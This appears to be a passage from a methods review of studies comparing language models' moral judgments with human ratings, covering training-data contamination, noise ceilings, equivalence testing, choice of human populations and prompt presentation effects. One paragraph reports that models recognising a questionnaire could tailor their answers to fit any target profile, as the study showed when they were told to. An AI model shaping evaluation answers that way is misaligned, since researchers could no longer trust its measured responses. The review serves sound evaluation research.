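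Together, the two studies suggest that recent models can judge new scenarios well when the text is coherent, and that GPT-4o-mini missed changes of meaning in clear sentences. A better test would keep the one-word edits but drop any pair that people find confusing, before anyone looks at the models' ratings. It would also report each model's results separately.

### Testing for prior exposure

Prior exposure means that a study's scenarios or results were in a model's training data. Exposure to the results matters more, because a model trained on a table of item means could repeat the human answers instead of judging the scenarios itself.

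*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models from six families for traces of four questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

Han and colleagues gave 21 models only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, and asked them to write the item. They scored how close each answer was in meaning to the real item, with 1 for identical text. The models averaged .31. For comparison, a short definition of the trait that the item measures averaged .32, so most of the models could reproduce roughly what a questionnaire was about but not its wording. GPT-5 scored .56 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored .46. When the task was to fill in an item's most important word, the models were right 39 per cent of the time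 on average, and GPT-5 was right 79 per cent of the time.

Models did much better at naming the trait behind an item, with an average score of .94 out of 1. This is weak evidence of exposure, although Han and colleagues also count it as contamination. Anyone who understands the sentence "I am proud of my country's history" can guess that it is about loyalty. Filling in a missing word is also partly guesswork. Success at writing an item from its number is harder to explain without exposure, but only some models clearly beat the benchmark on that task.

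Han and colleagues also told the models which score to aim for on each item. GPT-5 missed the target by 0.10 points on average, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale. A model that recognised a questionnaire could therefore adjust its answers to fit any profile, though the experiment doesn't show that models do this without being told to.

None of these tests used questionnaires that the models could not have seen. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, shows why such a control matters. GPT-6 Luna had to pick out the original description of a place from among altered copies. It chose the original 47.2 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing, both for public descriptions and for ones that had never appeared in public. The model apparently chose the unaltered text for its style, but without the unpublished descriptions the result would have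 looked like memorisation.

A drop in performance after rewording is another common sign of exposure. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that models' accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on ethics questions when the wording changed, compared with 2.1 points on history questions. The study also found that 22 per cent of a set of questions on moral disputes were online. If rewording simply made questions harder, accuracy on history should also have fallen sharply, unless ethics questions depend more on exact wording. Schröder and colleagues' results show that this is a serious possibility for moral scenarios.

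The paired scenarios from Dillion and colleagues give a rough limit on how much exposure could have helped the models. The originals had been in print for years, but the models had probably not seen the 72 rewordings. If both sets are equally difficult, exposure reduced the average error by about 0.08 points, and probably by no more than 0.20. That is too little to explain why models agree with people so well on short moral scenarios. The estimate doesn't cover exposure in other studies, though, and a newer model may have been trained on more of the original data.

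### A new crash for the driverless car

Earlier experiments found that people blame a machine more than a human driver for the same accident. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do the same, using a new scenario about driverless cars. To try to rule out the models copying human answers, the researchers collected both sets of answers at the same time, in 2023.

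The first scenario came from a published experiment and described a crash in which a partly automated car kills a pedestrian. In the original experiment, 325 Chinese participants rated blame from 1 to 10, giving the machine and its manufacturer 7.92 and the human driver 7.42. GPT-4 gave the machine and its manufacturer 9.01 and the driver 8.30, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference between the two. In four accident scenarios from other published experiments, GPT-4 again judged the driverless car's action to be more harmful and less morally right than a human driver's. But it rated the car's action as less intentional overall, while the original participants rated it as more intentional. A model that was only repeating published findings should have matched the direction of the intention result too.

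In the new scenario, a supermarket's delivery driver or automated vehicle swerves to avoid another car and kills a pedestrian. The researchers gave it to 259 Chinese participants and ran 234 separate chats with each model.

| Blame, from 1 to 10 | Human driver | Machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 |

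Neither model could have copied these human ratings, because they did not exist yet. The result is good evidence against memorised answers, but weaker evidence that the models worked out the asymmetry for themselves, because the researchers based the crash on one of the earlier experiments. A model that had read "people blame machines more" could apply that claim to any crash.

Both models are now old, so the sizes of these effects are of historical interest. The design is still useful, but the crash scenario has been in print since the paper came out, so researchers who want to test a current model in the same way need to write a new one.

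### Scenarios that do part of the work

A scenario the model has never seen may still differ from the situations a researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found that 54 per cent used artificial dilemmas, 35 per cent used staged everyday scenarios, and only 20 per cent used cases from real life. Nearly all the ethical theories behind the datasets came from Western philosophy and psychology.

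A large dataset can be as narrow as a small one. The datasets in the survey ranged from eight medical vignettes to over 97,000 cases, and the largest consisted entirely of trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice some people to save others. A model could match people's judgments on every one of these problems and still misjudge a broken promise. The 464 scenarios from 2023 are more varied, but each is only a brief description of something a person did.

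Short scenarios also show the reader which facts matter. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes how scenario writers keep only the facts with an obvious moral meaning, use words like "steal" or "save", and end with an explicit choice. Readers assume that everything in the text is relevant, whereas in real life they would first have to notice the important facts.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the same study, tests whether models can do this. It tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. For each of 12 dilemmas from published datasets, each model had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else it would want to know. Twenty-two people did the same for three dilemmas each. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers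 without giving their own verdict on the dilemma.

Kilov and colleagues turned these comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an answer from source *i* beats one from source *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

The human score is fixed at 0. GPT-4o scored 0.33 on identifying relevant features, which means its answer would beat the human one 58 per cent of the time. Scores for o1 (0.24), DeepSeek-V3 (0.17) and Claude (0.14) were also significantly above the human level. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

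The second experiment used 12 new scenarios with few morally loaded words and plenty of irrelevant detail. In one, a dying woman asks her grandson to have her life support switched off, and the text also mentions her blue hair, the white walls and the cold. This time Claude scored −0.35 on identifying relevant features, Gemini −0.21 and DeepSeek-V3 −0.14, all significantly below people. Claude's chance of beating the human answer fell from 53 to 41 per cent. Neither the other three models nor professional philosophers differed significantly from people.

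The reversal could come from the irrelevant details, the plainer language or the fact that the models had never seen the scenarios. Kilov and colleagues changed all of these at once, so the two experiments can't separate the effect of prior exposure from the difficulty of noticing what matters. Different people also wrote the human answers, and most of the judges lived in North America in the first experiment but in Britain in the second. Separating the causes would take four sets of scenarios, old and new, each in a tidy and a cluttered version, all rated by the same judges.

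The human baseline was also unusually strong. The researchers collected several human answers to each scenario and used the best one, but took the first answer from each model. This made the comparison harder for the models in both experiments, so it probably doesn't explain the reversal, but "below people" here means below the best of several human answers. The 12 new scenarios all concern personal relationships or everyday decisions, and none of the models is recent. The study shows that tidy scenarios can overstate a model's ability, but not how well today's models handle cluttered ones.

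### New scenarios need new human ratings

Writing new scenarios is the most direct way to avoid testing a model on ones it has already seen. It also lets the researcher choose what the set covers and collect human ratings in the same weeks as the model's answers, as in the last driverless-car experiment. However, a new scenario can still resemble an old one closely enough to help the model. Later models may also have seen any scenario that appears online, so some researchers may prefer to keep a few private for testing them.

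Researchers can avoid the cost of recruiting participants by using human data released after the model's training cutoff. Dillion and colleagues did this with large national samples from a survey on family and gender roles in 32 countries, released on 22 August 2025, after the training cutoffs of GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. But earlier rounds of the survey were already public, and a model could have learned each country's typical views from those. A model trained in 2026 may also have been trained on the 2025 release, and a model that can search the web during the test could find the data whatever its training cutoff.

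The correlations on this survey were only .60 and .50. This doesn't prove that models do badly on data they haven't seen, because the survey also covered a different subject and many more countries than the moral scenarios did, and either difference could have lowered the correlations.

Software can also generate far more scenarios from a template than a researcher could write by hand. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by a research group at the Australian National University, describes a method that Fränken and colleagues published in 2024. The method starts with a diagram of causes and effects, then fills in the people, actions and outcomes. In one dilemma, a policeman can remove graffiti only by covering up murals, so the harm is a means to his goal. In another, a nurse's new computer system makes some elderly patients uncomfortable, so the harm is a side effect.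 When the researchers changed that one feature, GPT-4 and Claude 2 both treated the two kinds of harm differently, as people do.

Generated variants protect against memorised answers to particular scenarios, but they all share a structure that a model may have seen many times. They can also be as strange as the elderly mosquito, so people should check that they make sense. GPT-5 might do a first check, since its estimates of confusion were close to people's.

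A researcher can generate a thousand scenarios in minutes, but none of them will have a human rating. The researcher can't reuse the rating of the scenario each one was based on, because changing one letter in the beard scenario moved people's judgment by 3.4 points. Asking another model to predict the human rating would only test whether two models agree.

A model should judge two sentences alike if they mean the same thing, and a researcher can check this without new human data by comparing the model's answers. MINT Lab cites a study of 20 models in which the best repeated their earlier choice only 60 to 80 per cent of the time when the same dilemma appeared in a different form. This inconsistency is a reason to distrust a single rating, but it doesn't show which version of the dilemma produces an answer closer to the human one.

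Testing whether a model agrees with people requires human ratings, and each added scenario raises the cost. Collecting 50 ratings for each of 200 variants takes 10,000 ratings, or 500 participants who each rate 20. A researcher with a smaller budget can draw a random sample of the variants and pay for ratings of only those. The agreement measured on the sample applies to the other variants from that template, within a margin of error, but not to moral scenarios in general.

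## How many participants, and which ones

A researcher who pays for new human ratings has to decide how many people will rate each scenario. The average rating only estimates what the whole population would say, and with 20 or 30 raters it can easily be off by half a point. Adding participants reduces this error, but not the error that comes from recruiting them from a different population than the one the researcher wants to describe.

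### The noise in an item mean

Suppose *n* people, drawn at random, rate one scenario, and ratings in their population have a standard deviation of σ. The sum of *n* independent ratings has a variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by *n* to get the item mean divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's item mean and the population average:

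Standard error = σ / √n

In about 95 per cent of samples, an item's mean rating falls within 1.96 standard errors of the population average. If ratings on a scale from −4 to +4 have a standard deviation of 1.8, then with 25 raters the standard error is 0.36 and the 95 per cent interval is about ±0.71 points. With 187 raters, roughly the number who rated each version of the scenarios in the study by Schröder and colleagues, the interval is about ±0.26 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many raters.

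If two laboratories each ask 25 people from the same population, noise in both item means gives the difference between them a standard deviation of √2 × 0.36, or 0.51. The average size of a normally distributed difference is about 0.80 times its standard deviation, so the two means will differ by about 0.41 points on average. A model that misses a published item mean by 0.4 points has therefore done as well as a repeat of the experiment would.

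Researchers can estimate this noise from their own data with a split-half comparison. They divide the raters at random into two halves and measure how far apart the halves' mean ratings are for each item. Dillion and colleagues (2026) did this 1,000 times and found the average gap of 0.23 points mentioned earlier. They don't state how many people rated each scenario, but with standard deviations of about 1.35, as in their data, that gap implies roughly 44 raters in each half, or about 90 of the 727 participants per scenario.

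The gap between halves overstates the noise in the full sample, because each half has fewer raters and the gap contains the errors of both. The item means from the full sample should be half as far from the population average as the halves are from each other, or about 0.12 points. A model that predicted the population average perfectly would have a mean squared error of about 0.02 against these ratings. Qwen-3-32B, the most accurate model in the study, had 0.57, so noise in the human ratings explains very little of its error.

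Dillion and colleagues also tested whether the average absolute gap was greater than zero. It was for every model, but it was also for all 1,000 splits of the human data. An absolute gap can't be negative, so any noise makes the average positive, and with 144 scenarios the test will detect it. They rightly warned against treating a significant result on this test as evidence of meaningful disagreement.

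### The highest correlation a perfect model could reach

Noise in the item means also limits how well anything can correlate with them. Let τ be the standard deviation of the population averages across scenarios. The item means in a sample vary more than this, because noise adds σ²/n to their variance. Reliability is the share of the total that reflects real differences between items:

Reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

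A perfect model would give every scenario its population average. The covariance between these ratings and the sample's item means is τ², because the noise is unrelated to the averages. Dividing by the two standard deviations, τ and √(τ² + σ²/n), gives the correlation the perfect model can expect, which is the noise ceiling:

Noise ceiling = √reliability

The table uses a standard deviation of 1.8 between raters. The wide set (τ = 2.8) mixes good and bad acts, while the narrow set (τ = 0.4) contains acts of similar severity.

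| Raters per scenario | 95% interval for an item mean | Average gap between two such samples | Noise ceiling, wide set | Noise ceiling, narrow set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±1.12 | 0.64 | .98 | .57 |
| 25 | ±0.71 | 0.41 | .99 | .74 |
| 50 | ±0.50 | 0.29 | .996 | .84 |
| 100 | ±0.35 | 0.20 | .998 | .91 |
| 187 | ±0.26 | 0.15 | .999 | .95 |

Ten raters are enough to correlate a model with people across a mixture of rescues and thefts, but not to find out which of several similar thefts people think is worst. If 25 people rated only the similar thefts, a model with a correlation of .70 would be close to perfect, since that is 94 per cent of the highest correlation the noise in the ratings allows. The same correlation would be poor for the mixture of rescues and thefts, where that limit is higher.

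Correlations between models and humans can be low even when the noise ceiling is high. On the reworded scenarios from Schröder and colleagues, the human item means had a standard deviation of 1.3, and each had a standard error of about 0.16. The noise ceiling was therefore about .99, but the models' correlations were between .46 and .64.

Using the observed spread of the item means as τ sets the ceiling too high, because the observed spread includes noise. With 25 raters and a true τ of 0.4, the observed spread will be about 0.54, and putting that into the formula gives a ceiling of .83 instead of .74. Subtracting σ²/n from the observed variance corrects for this and gives an estimate of τ². Another method is to correlate the item means from two halves of the sample. Their correlation, *r*, estimates the reliability of one half, and 2r/(1 + r) converts it to the reliability of the whole.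 If two halves of 25 people correlate at .55, the reliability of all 50 is .71 and the ceiling is .84.

One randomly chosen rater's answers would correlate with the population averages at about .84 on the wide set and .22 on the narrow one, both far below the ceiling.

These formulas treat a person's errors on different scenarios as independent, but usually the same people rate many scenarios, and some people rate more harshly than others throughout. Suppose this harshness has a standard deviation of 0.8 across people. It shifts all the item means up or down together, which doesn't affect a correlation, so the ceiling for 25 raters and the narrow set rises from .74 to .78. But it does add error to signed bias. The sample as a whole will typically be 0.16 points too harsh or too lenient, and only adding participants, not scenarios, can reduce that error.

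### Small samples and tests of equality

Small samples create a different problem when a researcher wants to show that a model and people agree. Suppose a pilot study asks 19 people and eight models to judge an act on the scale from −4 to +4. The people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 and the models' 0.5. The standard error of the difference between their averages is

√(1.8²/19 + 0.5²/8) = 0.45

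The difference has to exceed about 0.93 points to be statistically significant. If the models' average is 0.8 points lower than the people's, the test will find no significant difference, but the study is too small to tell where the true gap lies between zero and 1.7 points.

An equivalence test asks the question the right way round. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, Δ. The usual procedure, called TOST for "two one-sided tests", then tests two claims: that the true difference is −Δ or lower, and that it is +Δ or higher. If *d* is the observed difference, the test statistics are

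t₁ = (d + Δ) / standard error

t₂ = (d − Δ) / standard error

If the researcher can reject both claims at the 5 per cent level, they can conclude that the true difference lies between −Δ and +Δ. This is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely inside those limits.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used this test on new scenarios in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, a study of the internal workings of 14 models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mistral 7B. They needed more scenarios than the Moral Foundations Vignettes provide, so they had GPT-5-mini write new ones in the same style. To check these, they had 39 people, mostly doctoral students in computer science and psychology, rate a mixture of old and new scenarios for wrongness from 1 to 5, then compared the ratings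 of the two sets.

The original scenarios received 428 ratings and averaged 3.45, while the new ones received 850 and averaged 3.31. An ordinary t-test found no significant difference (p = .10), but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from about −0.03 to 0.31. Yu and colleagues then set the equivalence margin, Δ, at 0.299 points. With a difference of 0.14 and a standard error of 0.085, t₁ was 5.15 and t₂ was −1.87. The larger of the two p-values was .033, so they concluded that the two sets were practically equivalent.

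That conclusion depends on what Yu and colleagues counted as one observation. Each person rated old and new scenarios from two moral foundations, and the researchers calculated the difference between the old and new ratings separately for each foundation. This gave 77 differences from 39 people, which the test treated as independent. But someone who finds the new scenarios milder in one foundation may well find them milder in the other. If a person's two differences correlate at .3, the standard error rises by 14 per cent and the p-value rises to about .055, so the test no longer shows equivalence. Averaging each person's two differences and testing the 39 results would have avoided the problem.

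The choice of Δ is also questionable. Yu and colleagues defined it as 0.4 standard deviations of the differences and calculated the standard deviation from the same data, so if the ratings had been twice as noisy, the test would have allowed a gap of 0.6 points. Choosing Δ in scale points before collecting the data would be better. Even a sound test of this kind would only show that the two sets are about equally wrong on average. If the survey used all of the roughly 130 original vignettes, each got about three ratings, far too few for a useful item mean.

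To compare a model with people on a single scenario, a researcher might set the equivalence margin Δ at half a point on a scale from −4 to +4. With 25 raters and a standard deviation of 1.8, the 90 per cent interval is ±0.62. That is wider than the margin, so the study can't show equivalence even if the model's rating equals the human item mean exactly. The minimum is about 40 raters, and with that few the model's rating must match the human mean almost perfectly. With 187 raters, the study can show equivalence if the observed gap is below about 0.28 points.

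### Runs of a model are not participants

An ordinary statistical test is a poor way to compare runs of a model with human participants, because runs differ only by chance while people differ in their views. Collecting more runs, though much cheaper than recruiting more people, does not remove this difference.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) collected 30 people's answers to 60 scenarios from an earlier study by Joshua Greene and colleagues. It also ran text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two old GPT-3.5 models, 30 times on each scenario. Some scenarios were impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. Others were personal, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. People and both models endorsed the harmful act less often in the personal dilemmas.

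Garcia and colleagues reported the effect of dilemma type as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. It was 0.69 for people, 2.23 for text-davinci-002 and 12.11 for text-davinci-003. Because *d* also rises when responses vary less, these figures don't show that dilemma type changed text-davinci-003's endorsement rate 18 times as much as people's. Suppose people and a model both endorse the act 14 percentage points less often in personal dilemmas. If the standard deviation is 20 points between people and 1.2 points between runs, *d* is 0.7 for people and about 12 for the model. At a temperature of 0, the model's standard deviation might be zero, which would leave *d* undefined. Garcia and colleagues may be right that text-davinci-003 was more sensitive to dilemma type, but the evidence for that is in the endorsement rates.

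More model runs can also make a small gap statistically significant. Suppose 25 people rate an act with a standard deviation of 1.8, 500 runs of a model give a standard deviation of 0.54, and the two averages differ by 0.3 points. The classic t-test assumes that both groups have the same spread and estimates it from all 525 answers, nearly all of which come from the model. This gives a standard error of 0.13, which makes the gap significant (t = 2.2). Welch's t-test estimates the two spreads separately. This gives a standard error of 0.36, and the gap is far from significant (t = 0.8).

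Some researchers treat the human item mean as an exact number and test whether the model's average differs from it. No version of this test can show whether the model differs from the population. With 10,000 runs, even a gap of 0.02 points would be significant, but that would only show that the model's long-run average isn't exactly equal to the average of those 25 people, which is probably true.

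A sounder method is to average the model's runs into one rating per scenario, using enough runs that chance has a negligible effect on the average. The uncertainty should then come from the participants and the scenarios. One way to calculate it is the bootstrap, which resamples the participants and the scenarios separately, with replacement, and recalculates the agreement each time. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results gives an interval.

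Different models make a better sample than repeated runs of one model, but they aren't independent either. The Harvard Ash Center describes a study by Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu that gave models dilemmas in which both options have serious moral drawbacks. Models from four families (Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek) all chose the same option in nearly 87 per cent of trials. Four people drawn at random from a population that splits 80 to 20 on every dilemma would all agree only 41 per cent of the time.

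When *k* observations all correlate with each other at ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the eight models in the pilot study correlate at .5, their average is only as precise as that of about 1.8 independent models. It is also unclear what population the eight would represent, since nobody samples models at random. Reporting each model separately avoids both problems.

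### Who the participants are

The standard error assumes that participants are a random sample of the population, but most psychology experiments recruit volunteers online. Suppose 60 per cent of a country is religious, and religious people rate an act −2.5 on average while others rate it −0.5. The national average is −1.7. If only 30 per cent of the people on a recruitment platform are religious, their average will be −1.1. A thousand participants from that platform would estimate −1.1 precisely, and a model that answered −1.1 would appear perfectly accurate despite being 0.6 points from the national average.

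Researchers can correct a religious imbalance in a sample by weighting if they know each participant's religion and the national proportions. The American sample in the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues came from a platform called Connect and matched the population on ethnicity, gender and age. That improves on an unmatched sample but doesn't guarantee a match on religion, education or politics, which may matter more for moral judgments. The survey of family and gender roles used in the same study has a stronger design because its standards require a probability sample, in which chance decides who is invited, of at least 1,000 adults in each country.

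Excluding answers also changes the baseline. Garcia and colleagues removed answers that didn't commit to yes or no, such as "it depends": 58 of the 3,600 answers from people and text-davinci-002, and 180 of the 3,600 from people and text-davinci-003. The same 30 people supplied half of each set, so at most 58 of the removed answers were human and at least 122 came from text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-003 must therefore have avoided a clear answer at least twice as often as people did, and the exclusion removed that difference from the data.

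Checks for careless or automated answers are necessary but don't catch everything. A person can pass a bot check and then paste each question into a chatbot. If a tenth of the answers to a scenario came from a model that rates it −4, and real people average −2, the baseline would be −2.2. The model would then appear to agree with people more than it does, because the baseline includes its own answers.

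The language of a scenario can affect people's judgments. Research has found that people are more willing to sacrifice one person for several when they read a dilemma in a foreign language, possibly because a foreign language stirs less emotion. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude Sonnet the same 12 scenarios that earlier studies had given to Iranians who speak both Persian and English. Those studies presented the scenarios in both languages, and two of the studies also used Arabic. A baseline collected from these speakers in English may therefore differ from one collected from them in Persian.

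Both models switched between accepting and refusing such sacrifices depending on the scenario, which is evidence that models don't simply add up lives. The 1,675 participants were mostly Muslim, about two-thirds were women, and none was older than 48. Barabadi and colleagues regard this homogeneity as an advantage. Similar people tend to disagree less, which can make item means more precise, but the conclusion then applies only to people like them. A difference between Claude and this sample could reflect religion, age or nationality as easily as a difference between machines and humans.

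A baseline's date matters most for topics on which opinion is changing. One of the Iranian scenarios asks a hospital director whether to take their own son off a ventilator to save five patients with COVID-19. Someone who read it during the worst months of the pandemic may have answered differently from someone reading it today. Kirgis compared models from 2024 and 2025 with ratings of the Moral Foundations Vignettes published in 2015, so some of the gap could have come from how people's views changed over those ten years. Asking a few hundred people to rate some of the old scenarios now would show how much the ratings have changed.

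### Which population to compare a model with

Many baselines come from people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. Dillion and colleagues cite *Which Humans?*, a 2023 paper by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, for the point that models trained on Western text often disagree with people from other cultures. If so, when a model's answers correlate highly with those of American participants, the correlation is partly due to the choice of participants.

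Another 2023 paper by Atari and colleagues revised moral foundations theory after studying people outside the West. As Yu and colleagues note, it split fairness into equality (equal shares) and proportionality (rewards that match contributions). Two populations could give fairness the same overall rating while one cares mostly about equality and the other about proportionality. A model could match that baseline and still judge particular cases differently from people in each population.

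The survey of 32 countries shows how much a model's accuracy can depend on the population. Dillion and colleagues named a country in each prompt and asked the model to predict that country's average answer to each of the 36 questions on family and gender roles.

| Country | GPT-4.1, *r* | GPT-4.1, mean squared error | Llama-3.3-70B, *r* | Llama-3.3-70B, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | .69 | 0.25 | .61 | 0.22 |
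| Sweden | .78 | 0.31 | .75 | 0.28 |
| South Africa | .57 | 0.31 | .59 | 0.16 |
| India | .62 | 0.34 | .76 | 0.15 |
| Denmark | .66 | 0.59 | .72 | 0.37 |
| France | .49 | 0.63 | .44 | 0.49 |
| Japan | .34 | 0.84 | .13 | 0.64 |

The United States was among the three countries where each model was most accurate, and both models were least accurate in Japan. But accuracy didn't split simply between the West and everywhere else. Llama-3.3-70B had its smallest errors in India and South Africa, and both models did worse in France than in India or South Africa. GPT-4.1 ordered the Danish answers almost as well as the American ones, but its mean squared error was more than twice as large for the Danish answers.

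With at least 1,000 respondents per country, noise in the human averages would add only about 0.001 to these errors. The number of questions is a bigger limitation. With only 36, the 95 per cent interval for GPT-4.1's correlation is roughly .47 to .83 in the United States and .01 to .60 in Japan. The gap between the top and bottom of the list is probably real, but the order of countries in the middle means little. A model that predicts a country's averages well may still predict individuals there poorly. When Llama-3.3-70B answered as individual respondents with given demographic details, its largest errors were in India.

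A worldwide average still requires choosing a population. The survey aims for about 1,400 respondents per country, so an unweighted average counts Iceland roughly as much as India. Weighting by population would make India count several thousand times as much as Iceland. Neither average describes what people in any one country think, and both leave out every country that didn't take part.

The right baseline population depends on the claim being tested. Researchers testing whether a model can predict opinion in Japan should compare its answers with those of a sample of Japanese adults, and the prompt should ask about Japanese adults. If they want to replace participants with a model, the baseline should be the people the experiment would otherwise have recruited, even if they are all American students. If they are studying a chatbot's values, the relevant people are its users and anyone else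 its advice affects, who may live in dozens of countries.

If a claim is about people in general, the researcher needs several populations and should report the distances between them. Suppose Americans average 2.2 on a 1-to-5 scale, Japanese people average 3.0, and a model answers 2.6. The model looks 0.4 points too high if compared only with Americans, and 0.4 points too low if compared only with Japanese people. With both baselines, the researcher can see that the model is closer to each population than the two populations are to each other.

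## Differences in how people and models are asked

People and models usually rate the same scenario in very different sessions. Participants in the study by Schröder and colleagues read the instructions once, then rated each of 30 scenarios once, in random order. After the first few, a participant knows roughly how bad the acts in the study get and can keep later ratings consistent with earlier ones.

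Researchers often send a model one scenario per call, so its context doesn't include the other 29 scenarios. They may also show it rated examples, require it to answer with only a number, let it reason first, repeat the question hundreds of times, or discard its refusals. Each of these choices can change a rating.

### What else the respondent has seen

Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory (1965) describes how the other items in a set affect a rating. According to the theory, people place an item partly by its position between the lowest and highest items, and partly by how many items rank below it:

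Range value = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

Frequency value = (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

Rating = w × range value + (1 − w) × frequency value

Here *s* is the item's severity, N is the number of items and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose six misdeeds have severities of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, and *w* is 0.5. The act with severity 5 has a range value of 0.5 and a frequency value of 0.8, so its rating is 0.65, or 2.6 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. If the same act appears alongside acts with severities of 0, 7, 8, 9 and 10, its range value is still 0.5 but its frequency value falls to 0.2, so its rating on the wrongness scale falls to 1.4.

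*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments in which changing how often blue stimuli appeared shifted which colours people called blue. Range-frequency theory could predict the size of the shift. Levari and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect in moral judgment. When unethical research proposals became rare, people began to judge innocuous ones as unethical. The human ratings in the 2023 comparison came from five papers, each with its own mix of scenarios, so people may have rated a moderately bad act more mildly in one paper than they would have in another.

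A model that sees one scenario per call cannot compare it with others. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested what difference this makes. They asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano, Kimi K2.5 and an earlier base model, Llama 3.1 405B.

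GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated the amounts of money in three ways: in separate prompts, one after another with their earlier ratings in view, and all in one list. Marks and Vollberg described the ratings with a power function, in which the strength of feeling is proportional to the amount raised to an exponent. With an exponent of 1, ten times the money gets a rating ten times as strong.

| Presentation | Exponent | Rating for £10 compared with £1 |
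|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 0.16 to 0.20 | 1.4 to 1.6 times as strong |
| In sequence, earlier ratings in view | 0.34 to 0.56 | 2.2 to 3.6 times |
| All in one list | 0.87 to 0.98 | 7.4 to 9.5 times |

Asking models to rate each amount in a separate prompt also produced a difference from people. Eight of the nine post-trained models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, whereas people in the same task rate them about equally. Gemini 3 Flash put small gains 76 per cent of the way to the top of the scale and small losses 19 per cent of the way to the bottom. The asymmetry disappeared in GPT-5 nano and slightly reversed in Kimi K2.5 when they rated all the amounts in one list.

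The sequential version is closest to what participants do, and it gave the least uniform results. Some simulated participants' ratings formed nearly straight lines, while others gave almost any gain the same high rating. The list version also changed the answer format, so comparison may not be the only reason its ratings were straighter. These are ratings of money, but if moral ratings behave the same way, a model that sees one act at a time will rate minor wrongs almost as harshly as serious ones, which would look like the exaggeration that Grizzard found. Researchers could easily test this by giving a model the whole set in a new random order for each run and checking whether the exaggeration shrinks.

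### Examples, reasoning and refusals

Rated examples give a model information that participants don't have. The 16 examples in the 2023 study showed GPT-3.5 how human averages are spread over the scale, including how rarely they reach −4 or +4. This helps when the aim is to predict other averages, but it is a problem for a study of whether the model is harsher than people, because the examples can move the model's ratings closer to human ones.

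A model writes its answer one token at a time, computing each token from the text so far, so its rating can be affected by reasoning it writes beforehand but not by an explanation it writes afterwards. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) therefore varied whether models gave their reasons before or after deciding.

The evidence is mixed on how much reasoning changes models' moral answers. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba with reasoning switched off, and found only marginal differences when it was switched on. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), reasoning reduced but did not remove the effect of irrelevant context in clear-cut scenarios. A system prompt intended to reduce the effect made it larger in Gemma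 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B.

Even the language a model reasons in can affect its answers. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) tested versions of Claude, GPT-OSS, Grok, GLM, DeepSeek, Magistral, Ernie, Qwen and Nemotron on stories from a Reddit advice forum. Switching only the reasoning language between English and Chinese changed 12 to 32 per cent of a model's verdicts, though some of those changes may be random variation between runs.

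Models also refuse some questions, which participants rarely do. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports frequent refusals in initial tests with dilemmas about self-driving cars. Researchers may exclude refusals or repeat the question until they get an answer. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* allowed up to ten attempts, although most models needed fewer than two on average. If a model refused 60 per cent of the time, ten attempts would produce an answer for 99.4 per cent of scenarios, and those answers alone would not show that the model usually refuses. Researchers should report the refusal rate on the first attempt next to the ratings.

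### Labels and order in the Moral Machine dilemmas

Many studies use a choice between two options instead of a rating. The best-known human baseline of this kind is the Moral Machine, an online experiment by Awad and colleagues (2018) about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. People chose which of two groups the car should spare. The groups differed in features such as age, number and species.

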